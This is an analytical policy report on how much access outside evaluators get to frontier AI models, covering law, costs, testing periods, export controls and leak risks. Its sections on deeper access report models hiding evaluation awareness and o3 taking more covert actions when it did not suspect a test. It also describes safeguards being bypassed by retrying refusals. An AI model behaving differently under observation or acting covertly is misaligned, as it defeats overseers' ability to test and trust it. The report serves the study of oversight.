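The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. The European Union's 2016 directive on trade secrets has a similar condition. A developer that gave its training recipe to an evaluator with no duty of confidentiality could lose legal protection for it against everyone, including rivals who got the recipe later.

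The law gives developers a good reason to demand confidentiality agreements, mark documents as secret and limit who reads them. But a company can share a secret under a suitable contract and keep its legal protection, so the law does not require developers to refuse access.

Contracts also fill gaps in the law. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act does not treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret, so an evaluator who worked out a model's width from its logits might not break trade-secret law. A contract can forbid reverse engineering, but it is worth only what the developer can recover by enforcing it, which is little if the evaluator is a small nonprofit or the secret has reached a company abroad.

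The terms that matter most to the public are those on publishing results. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared developers' practices in late 2025, partly from their answers to a survey. Anthropic let outside evaluators publish their reports after it had reviewed and possibly redacted them. OpenAI required evaluators to get approval before publishing anything based on testing before release, but they could publish freely about their independent tests of the released model. OpenAI also made the final decision on which of the evaluators' findings went into its system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks. Google DeepMind did not name its outside testers, and its own staff wrote the reports.

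A company that reviews an evaluator's report before publication can remove information that should stay secret, such as a working method for getting round a safeguard. It can also soften an embarrassing finding, and readers cannot tell which has happened. They can judge better when the evaluator publishes separately, as METR did with its full report on GPT-5.

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person who confidentially reports a suspected violation of law to a government official is not liable for revealing a trade secret in the report. This protection would not cover an evaluator who reports a model they think is dangerous but lawful.

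### Why the developer offers too little

Suppose an outside test has a 2% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cause $5 billion of harm. Its expected benefit is $100 million. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, the test is worth $10 million to the developer.

| | To the developer | To society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit of the test | $10 million | $100 million |
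| Expected loss from a leak | $20 million | $20 million |
| Result | −$10 million | +$80 million |

The developer refuses a test that would leave society $80 million better off. Economists call the $90 million that goes to other people an externality, a benefit or cost that falls on people other than the one making the decision.

The social cost of a leak could be lower than $20 million, because some of what the developer loses goes to a rival or to customers who pay less. It could also be far higher if the leak gave careless people a dangerous model. Refusing access is therefore not always bad for the public, even when the developer is thinking only of its profits.

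If better safeguards cut the chance of a leak from 1% to 0.4%, the expected loss falls to $8 million, and the developer would then gain by agreeing to the test. Making the developer liable for 30% of the harm would have a similar effect, because its own benefit from the test would rise to $30 million.

Delaying a launch can cost a developer much more than the risk of a leak. If twenty business days of testing push the launch back by 28 calendar days, and the developer's lead shrinks by the same amount, it loses about $460 million, 23 times the expected loss from the leak. The developer can avoid this by having outsiders test the model while it prepares the launch. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the model may change so much during those weeks that the tested version differs from the released one.

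A developer that delays a release by four weeks for testing falls behind its rivals unless they wait too. A company might therefore sensibly support a rule that makes every developer wait, while refusing to wait alone.

### How long testers have had

Apollo Research and AISI each had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week. The Future of Life Institute records longer periods for some other 2025 models.

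| Model | Longest outside test before release | Deepest access reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under a week | An early version of the model |
| GPT-5 | 2 to 3 weeks | Helpful-only or base model, no filters |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 to 5 weeks | Outputs only, no filters |
| Grok-4 | Over 5 weeks | Helpful-only or base model, no filters |

The figures for the last three models come from the companies and give the longest time any one evaluator had, so other evaluators may have had much less. xAI, which makes Grok, did not name its evaluators, and outsiders cannot easily check what they did in their five weeks. The comparison found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

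None of the access in the table includes the model's internals, so all of it fits the lowest of the three levels that Charnock and colleagues propose. In January 2026, they found no developer that appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days. If xAI's answer is accurate, xAI is an exception that did not appear in their public sources.

A company's staff may also be using a model widely before its pre-release tests finish. OpenAI deployed GPT-5 widely among its own staff before outside safety tests of the model finished. xAI reported that its tests finished before broad internal deployment. The timing matters for dangers that arise inside the company, such as a model interfering with its own monitoring.

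Outside testers' access in 2026 has been mixed. Irregular still typically gets 48 to 72 hours for testing, and AISI reportedly got no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Apollo Research and Transluce have more time inside OpenAI, but they are examining the company and several of its models rather than a single release.

Short testing periods limit the kinds of tests evaluators can run as well as the number. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. A model may then score poorly on a test of dangerous capabilities more because the test was faulty than because the model is harmless.

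A developer can partly make up for a short testing period by giving deeper access, for example to log-probabilities. A developer worried about revealing its training methods can offer more access to the model and fewer documents about its training. These trade-offs have limits, because even an evaluator with the full training dataset would struggle to find some hidden behaviours through prompts alone, and one with white-box access needs time to use it.

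### What shallow access misses

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for deeper access. It argues that evaluators who see only outputs can miss dangerous behaviour and misread its causes. It calls for white-box access and for "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer trained and tested the model.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is five tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible triggers. Trying them all at a billion a second would take more than 300 million years. Evaluators can therefore test only a tiny sample, which they choose based on their guesses about where the danger lies.

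With access to gradients, an evaluator can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely and use that to guide the search for prompts that produce one. With access to activations, they can alter the model's intermediate numbers and see whether a suppressed behaviour returns. Charnock and colleagues cite later experiments, including work by Che and colleagues (2025), in which such methods exposed capabilities and vulnerabilities that prompting had missed. Casper co-wrote both the 2024 paper and Charnock's, so they are not independent assessments. Most of their evidence also comes from open-weight models.

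Testers can also misread why a model gave a particular output. A model that refuses a question about a toxin may be unable to answer it, or its training or system prompt may forbid the subject. Giving testers the system prompt and a helpful-only version of the model, one not trained to refuse, would resolve much of this uncertainty without revealing the model's internals.

A newer difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) bases its main argument on this problem. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, more tests of the same kind will not reveal how it behaves when it does not suspect one.

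Apollo Research and OpenAI tested the effect on OpenAI's o3. They edited the model's written reasoning as it worked and measured how often it then took covert actions.

| Change to o3's reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| Removed thoughts about being in a test | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Inserted thoughts about being in a test | 24.5% | 18.6% |

In the first experiment, the rate in the ordinary test was little more than half the rate after the suspicion was removed. In the second, adding the suspicion improved the model's behaviour, which makes the result more convincing. Any other disturbance from editing the text would not easily explain why the two edits had opposite effects.

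An evaluator could run the o3 experiment with less than full white-box access. They would only need to change the model's reasoning and let it continue, which a developer could allow through an API without revealing activations or weights. This is a strong case for extending access modestly.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without saying so in its reasoning. Anthropic studied Claude Mythos Preview using probes and a tool that turns activations into words. It found unspoken signs of evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases and spoken ones in 0.8%, according to Apollo Research. An evaluator who read all of the model's reasoning would have missed most of these cases. With another such tool, Anthropic found signs 16% of the time when the model had said nothing about a test. These tools can raise false alarms, so the figures are better evidence that hidden awareness exists than of how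 common it is.

Anthropic also suppressed the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Outside evaluators with ordinary access could not have run this experiment. Apollo Research therefore proposes giving evaluators the same access as the developer's own testers, or equivalent access, unless the developer can show that evaluators don't need it. At present, the burden is on evaluators to justify each request.

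Apollo Research, an evaluator that would benefit from deeper access, wrote the piece with AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing. But the piece's main figures come from developers' own studies or joint work with them, and developers had little reason to exaggerate how weak their tests were.

As of January 2026, no outside trial had directly compared white-box methods with behavioural tests on a closed model, so nobody could say how often white-box methods would have changed a decision about release. The case for them is strongest for detecting deception and hidden behaviour. Watching a model attempt a hacking exercise may be enough to establish whether it can complete one.

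### Is security a pretext?

Critics suspect that developers use security as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. A 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues, cited by Hurel and colleagues, found that access policies varied greatly among the major companies, and that some gave outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. Kembery and colleagues warned the same year that very strict policies could centralise power and stifle important research.

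Developers respond that access must match the need and the evaluator's ability to protect what it receives. The Frontier Model Forum says its members should provide "only the minimum information necessary", protect training data and weights, and require assessors to demonstrate good security before giving them privileged access. It adds that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work, and the quality of their methods varies.

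Three incidents give this answer some support. LLaMA leaked from a programme for approved researchers, the breach at Mercor may have exposed several developers' training methods, and one faulty setting at Irregular let models from four developers reach the internet.

Other evidence suggests that security only partly explains why developers limit testing before release. Developers have let contractors such as Mercor see valuable training methods when this helped them build better models. They have also offered ordinary customers fine-tuning and log-probabilities on some earlier models, and have put model weights on the servers of several cloud companies. These arrangements bring in money or improve the product, while an evaluator may find problems with it. If a company accepts a security risk for commercial benefit but refuses a similar risk for evaluation, security is not its only concern.

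Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute or stated publicly that they did not keep evaluators' prompts and answers, and OpenAI offered the same on request where feasible. This protects the evaluators' tests, which would lose their value if a developer trained on them, but it also removes records that the developer could use to detect copying. Developers who accept this apparently don't regard recognised evaluators as likely copiers, which weakens any claim that they must refuse deeper access mainly to prevent distillation.

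The restrictions are easier to judge one at a time.

| Restriction | Effect on the risk of a leak | Other interest it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping weights on the developer's servers | Large | Few |
| Withholding details of the training data | Large | Hiding weak or embarrassing methods |
| Confidentiality until launch | Moderate | Surprise at the launch |
| One week of testing instead of four | Small | An earlier launch |
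| Approval of the evaluator's conclusions | Small, beyond removing secrets | Reputation |

Security is a convincing reason for the first two restrictions but a poor one for the last two. A thief with access to an evaluator's account could do a lot of damage in one week, so extending access by three weeks adds much less risk than granting it in the first place. The cost of delaying a release explains short tests better than security does.

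Inexperience is another explanation for the limits on testing, apart from security and bad faith. In a 2025 policy paper cited by Hurel and colleagues, the UK government found that evaluators "struggle to access the information they need". It attributed this to commercial sensitivity, security and the lack of established ways for companies to share information. Apollo Research concedes that researchers still have to work out the technical details of secure white-box testing.

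Developers have sometimes given government institutes more access. OpenAI and Anthropic let AISI and its US counterpart examine several versions of their safeguards, and gave them details of the safeguards' design, known weaknesses and the scores the safeguards assigned to individual requests. Charnock and colleagues report that this helped the institutes find vulnerabilities more accurately. The companies had an obvious interest in this work because it improved defences they were about to rely on.

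The embedded assessments that began in autumn 2026 suggest that developers could have offered more access earlier, at least on their own premises. The best practical test of a developer's motives is how it responds when an evaluator offers to work on site, take nothing away and let the company remove genuine secrets from the report. Refusing such an offer is hard to justify on security grounds.

### What the European Union requires

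The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which covers dangers such as large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control. A provider can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or in another suitable way. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, including by demanding access to a model or ordering its recall.

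The Code calls for qualified independent evaluators to test a model in addition to the developer's own staff. According to the Future of Life Institute, the evaluators should get access that can include activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They should also receive relevant training data and earlier test results. A developer may not store or analyse their prompts and answers without their express permission. Apollo Research reads the list of model internals as applying to in-house evaluators and wants official guidelines on what outsiders should receive.

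The term "appropriate" access is open to interpretation. The Code distinguishes "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, which Charnock and colleagues match to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, with black-box access as the minimum. But under the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), appropriate measures will "often" mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. On that reading, grey-box access should be normal for a potentially dangerous model, and a developer offering less would have to explain why.

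The Code is firmer about testing time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were much shorter, although both models came out within weeks of the rules taking effect and a year before enforcement.

A developer can avoid outside testing in two situations. The first is when it has already shown that a comparable model is safe. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three models together, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company shows that Opus, the most capable, is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little more to do for them. This saves evaluators from repeating work, but it depends on the smaller models having no dangerous ability or weakness that the largest lacks.

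The exception also applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators must meet strict security and confidentiality requirements, and the developer has a large say in whether they do. A developer that judges evaluators more strictly will have fewer candidates and can claim the exception more easily. A public list of approved evaluators would make that claim easier to check.

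### The American framework

The US government has relied on voluntary agreements, but it also has powers that make them less than fully voluntary. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, it gave the Treasury and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, 60 days to create a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The agencies would use this measure to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and would also design a voluntary framework for those models. Because the threshold depends on hacking ability, a model that is dangerous only in other ways might not qualify.

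The order lets the government have a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). At $500 million a month, a 90-day delay would cost a developer about $1.5 billion, a 30-day delay about $500 million and a 14-day delay about $230 million, so companies had a financial reason to seek a shorter period.

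Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the agencies had finished the framework by their 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

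*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer that has seen this may find it hard to refuse a voluntary test.

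Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could restrict access for AISI and any international research body, however good their security. Such a ban could be another reason Anthropic decided not to give AISI Mythos 5.1, although no public evidence connects the two.

In September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which includes independent audits of the companies themselves and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It had no deadlines until the White House published some in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal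 team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

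## Dangerous capabilities spreading too early

Governments worry about frontier models mainly because they could harm people who neither build nor use them. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital, the hospital suffers even if it never dealt with the developer. Premature diffusion, the spread of a dangerous capability before safeguards and defences are in place, mostly harms such third parties. Ho and colleagues described these harms as global externalities because a country cannot keep them out by regulating only its own developers. When hacking ability leaks, the danger to the public depends more on who gets it and whether their targets have patched their software than on what the developer loses.

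### How a leak uses up the time to prepare

A simple model counts months from the day a capability first exists inside a developer. Defenders need *D* months to prepare for it. Without a leak, it becomes widely available after *L* months, when other developers catch up or someone releases an open-weight model. A leak in month *t* brings that date forward. Exposure is the time during which attackers have the capability and defenders are not ready:

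exposure without a leak = max(0, *D* − *L*)

exposure with a leak = max(0, *D* − *t*)

The "max" sets exposure to zero if defenders finish early. With *D* = 6, *L* = 8 and *t* = 1, defenders would have finished two months early without the leak, but the leak leaves them exposed for five months.

| Situation | *D* | *L* | *t* | Exposure without a leak | Exposure with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
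| Defenders on schedule, early leak | 6 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Defenders finish before the leak | 3 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Defenders late anyway, early leak | 12 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Defenders late anyway, late leak | 12 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

If defenders would have been late even without a leak, the leak adds *L* − *t* months, no matter how late they would have been. If defenders finish before the leak, the leak adds nothing, although it may still ruin the developer's lead.

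In the model, all defenders become ready at once, but a bank may be ready in weeks while a small clinic may take years. A leak in the model also reaches everyone, but a foreign intelligence service that stole the weights would have good reason to keep them to itself, so only its own targets would face the capability early.

*L* is the easiest of the three quantities to estimate, because researchers can measure how long earlier capabilities took to reach open-weight models. Nobody knows *t* until someone discovers the leak. *D* is the hardest to estimate, because it depends partly on flaws that nobody has found yet.

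Secrecy cannot make *L* infinite, because training a model to a fixed level of performance gets cheaper over time. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a $200 million training run would cost $20 million after two years and $2 million after four.

### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability by matching each open model to the closed models that performed about as well and counting the months between their releases. The best open model in the study was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated company network, where a complete attack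 has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier.

The resulting lag of 4 to 7 months was shorter than the 6 to 10 months that AISI had measured through most of 2025. Other estimates are similar. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research put open models about 5.7 months behind on offensive hacking tasks. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general capability between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the best open model was 6 to 7 months behind on hacking. These groups used different tests, so their figures do not establish whether the gap is closing, but all are under a year.

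A single benchmark can hide the gap in capabilities. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But it trailed both on a test of turning flaws into working attacks, which is closer to what a criminal needs.

Past lags also may not predict how long open models will take to match a sudden jump. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warned that its estimate did not predict when open models would match them. If Epoch AI's lag applies to GLM-5.3, which came out in August, that model had caught up with the closed models of January or February, which predate both jumps.

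These studies start counting at the closed model's public release, but evaluators may get access earlier. If a developer has a model for two months before releasing it and open models take another six to match it, *L* is eight months. An evaluator who receives the model after one month could leak it at *t* = 1.

### Mythos Preview and the defenders' head start

Anthropic tried to give defenders time by giving only them access to Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the April announcement of a programme to use the model for defence, it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The flaws the model had already found included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other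 organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in free use of the model.

Finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in its 22 May update that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which have public code and are often maintained by volunteers. It reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75 by the time of the update. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

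These numbers give a rough idea of *D*. Anthropic put the average time to fix a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average leaves out flaws not yet fixed. It expected its scans to have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code. Maintainers fixed 75 in the six weeks or so after the April launch, or about 50 a month, and at that pace they would need six and a half years to fix them all. The pace should rise, because many of the reports were recent and companies can repair their own code faster. Businesses used a publicly available Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

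Outsiders have had trouble checking the progress. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme a public relations success, found "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic withheld details. Anthropic said that publishing a flaw before users have installed the fix helps attackers. The software industry usually waits 90 days to publish a flaw, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available. That justifies some of the secrecy in May but is a weaker excuse later. After five months, the security company VulnCheck found that Anthropic had updated its public list of flaws only twice, in bulk, and that the data contained many discrepancies.

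Even publishing a fix can help attackers, because the changed code reveals where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 an attack. Defenders therefore have to include the time until users install an update in *D*.

Anthropic widened access in stages. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and acknowledged that Anthropic had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards it considered far stronger than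 any before. The first defenders therefore had about two months' head start over the public, or slightly more if they began before the announcement. In October Anthropic set up three access tiers through which security professionals can apply to use advanced models with fewer blocks.

Preparation may take much longer in biology than in software. *Closing the AI Security Gap* considers a similar jump in biological capability plausible within 6 to 12 months, and notes that detecting threats and developing countermeasures both take longer to scale up. A vaccine needs trials and factories, while a software company can send a fix to every customer overnight. If *D* is several years and *L* is eight months, most of the exposure will occur even without a leak, but an early leak still adds months in which people have no protection.

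### Safeguards in copied models

Anthropic argues that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the originals. It has published no measurements to support this, but the claim is plausible. A copier trains the new model on the original's useful answers and can discard its refusals. The copier also does not get the developer's separate classifiers or account monitoring.

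Safeguards in recent open-weight models barely hindered AISI's hacking evaluations. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. This is only indirect evidence about distillation. AISI did not test whether the models were distilled, so its results don't show which safeguards distillation itself removes.

Where a model's safeguards came from may hardly matter if its weights are public, because users can train it to stop refusing. It matters more for a copy offered only through an API, where the maker could add filters. Developers can also create dangerous capabilities without copying another model. Z.ai, for example, trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

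### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable or Mythos models. The order covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

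The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to public reports cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had warned officials that researchers could use one to reach the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), however, said that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had found a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic claimed that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same.

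If Anthropic was right, withdrawing the models kept very little from attackers, because they could already get the same help elsewhere. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic was right. Anthropic did concede that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible and that someone would eventually find a jailbreak that worked broadly.

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence. It often sends such letters about chip exports to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the action and that the law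 did not require them to.

On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted Mythos 5 partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the order. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to DW, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In the exposure model, a control of this kind helps if it delays attackers more than defenders. The June order cut off both groups, taking a tool away from legitimate security teams for up to 19 days, and it did not slow developers of open-weight models abroad. It may still have prevented some attacks in those weeks, and it gave Anthropic a strong reason to examine the jailbreak.

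### What the controls mean for foreign institutions

The June letter treated remote access through an API as an export, even though the weights stayed on servers in the United States. Companies still relied on the department's opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which took the opposite view of remote access to cloud software. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

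If the department's reading stands, an outside institution cannot avoid export controls by leaving the weights with the developer. That arrangement greatly reduces the risk of theft, but the June order depended on the user's nationality. An international research body with staff from 30 countries could need licences for most of them, and an American evaluator could need licences for its foreign employees.

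Anthropic reported that AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's release. AISI would need a licence to continue this work under an order like the one in June, because that order covered allies as well as adversaries. After users in allied countries lost access overnight, a University of Surrey paper advised governments to negotiate guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts.

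Access remained uneven after the controls ended. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes the September decision to leave AISI out as the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations got access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 that month, after months of talks. British officials feared a wider turn towards protectionism. However, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier, so the evidence for a general American policy is weak.

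### The case against restricting access

Restricting access gives a few companies and officials the power to decide who may defend themselves with the best tools. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* objects mainly to the lack of published criteria and of any way for those left out to appeal, and less to tiered access itself. Being a "trusted partner" of the US government may also be commercially valuable. Without a common standard, each developer has to negotiate alone with the government and can do little to resist its demands. The European Union's power to demand access, by contrast, comes from a published law.

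Restriction also delays the defenders it excludes. Project Glasswing had about 200 member organisations after its June expansion, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. The exposure model can include this delay. If a group of defenders can start work only in month *s*, its exposure without a leak is:

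max(0, *s* + *D* − *L*)

A group that starts immediately with *D* = 6 and *L* = 8 has no exposure. A group that has to wait until month 8, when attackers also get the capability, is exposed for six months, which is worse than the five months caused by the early leak in the first example. The calculation overstates the harm to organisations that mostly use other companies' software, because they benefit when a Glasswing partner fixes it. It is more accurate for organisations that maintain their own code.

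Critics add that these measures may delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by only months. The White House's voluntary framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and restricting American models may push other countries towards Chinese ones. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face and that Singapore's national AI programme builds on it. RUSI also worries that focusing on frontier models distracts from basic protections such as secure logins. In late 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model and the group's own software to automate most of a cyber operation against about 30 targets.

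Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. A critic quoted in TNW's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

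A delay of a few months helps software security if defenders can use the time. Six months covers two of the usual 90-day waits before publishing a flaw. The delay helps much less if most defenders spend it waiting for access. The objection that restriction gains too little time is therefore strongest against blanket bans like the June order, and weaker against a staged release that keeps adding defenders. Z.ai planned a shorter staged release for GLM-5.3, with selected security partners using the model for two weeks before the company released the weights. Two weeks is about how long maintainers took, on average, to fix a serious flaw found with Mythos Preview.

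### How much evaluators add to the risk

Evaluators are one of many possible sources of a leak. The developer's employees, cloud companies and contractors may have access before outside testing begins. The people who used Mythos Preview without permission reportedly got in through a contractor's environment. After release, customers vastly outnumber evaluators. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

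Suppose there is a 10% chance that a capability leaks in month 1 through one of these other routes, and that an evaluator adds an independent 1% chance. The total becomes:

1 − (0.90 × 0.99) = 10.9%

With *D* = 6 and *L* = 8, a leak causes five months of exposure. The expected exposure rises from 0.50 months to 0.545, or by a little over one day. The probabilities are invented, and one day of exposure to a very dangerous capability could still cause serious harm. But the evaluator's work may help defenders prepare sooner, for example by revealing which attacks the model makes easier. That work would have to shorten *D* by about 12 days to offset the added risk.

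The balance improves if defenders will be late. With *D* = 10, they face two months of exposure even without a leak, so each day of preparation they save shortens their exposure whether or not the model leaks. The evaluator then needs to save them only about two days. If the developer keeps the test results to itself, the test may save defenders no time, though it could still lead the developer to strengthen its safeguards or delay the release.

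These figures depend heavily on the kind of access, because a developer can close an API account but cannot recall a copy of the weights. If an evaluator with its own copy added a 10% chance of a leak instead of 1%, the total chance would be 19%, and the expected exposure in the first example would nearly double, to 0.95 months.

An evaluator's share of the risk is largest before release, when few other outsiders have the model, and it shrinks as customers and rival developers get the same capability. Once an open-weight model has the same dangerous capabilities, a leak of the closed model no longer makes them available sooner. The developer may still lose secrets and sales, but it can no longer refuse access on the grounds that those capabilities would spread too early.

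## Access arrangements that reduce the risk of copying

A developer can give outsiders a model's answers, or some measurements of what happens inside it, while keeping the weights on its own servers. Researchers call this structured access, because outsiders work through an interface or in a place that the developer controls. The table compares six arrangements, starting with the one that exposes the weights least.

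| Arrangement | What the evaluator sends | What runs, and where | What comes out | Copying route it closes | Copying route it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited API account | Prompts | The model, on the developer's servers | Text | Taking the weights | Distillation |
| API with chosen measurements | Prompts and requests for measurements | The model, on the developer's servers | Text, log-probabilities, some activations | Taking the weights | Faster distillation, clues to the architecture |
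| Evaluator's code on the developer's machines | A program and test data | The program and the model, in a sandbox | Results the developer has checked | Bulk export of answers and activations | Data hidden in the results |
| Secure enclave | Encrypted questions and code | Both sides' code, on a protected chip | Results both sides agreed to release | Reading the weights in the enclave | Distillation if the answers come out, flaws in the chip |
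| Supervised on-site work | Its staff | Tests on the developer's computers | Notes and a report, after a check | Bulk copying of files | What people remember |
| Transfer of the weights | Nothing | The model, on the evaluator's machines | Whatever the evaluator chooses | None | All of them |

The arrangements would rank differently by risk to the training recipe, because someone who works in a developer's office can learn more about its methods than someone who receives only the weights.

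### Sending prompts, requests and programs

An API account that returns only text protects the weights well, but its answers can still be used for distillation. To reduce this risk, a developer can set the account's usage allowance to fit an agreed test plan. Hurel and colleagues also recommend limiting each account to a defined task. An account for biology tests, for example, would not include the tools for a hacking test.

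Most evaluators had only black-box API access at the end of 2025, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues for regular outside audits of AI companies. The proposal estimates that an audit based mainly on API access would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A longer audit with grey-box access might cost $1 million or more, and continuous white-box oversight might cost several million dollars a year. The proposal describes these estimates as very uncertain.

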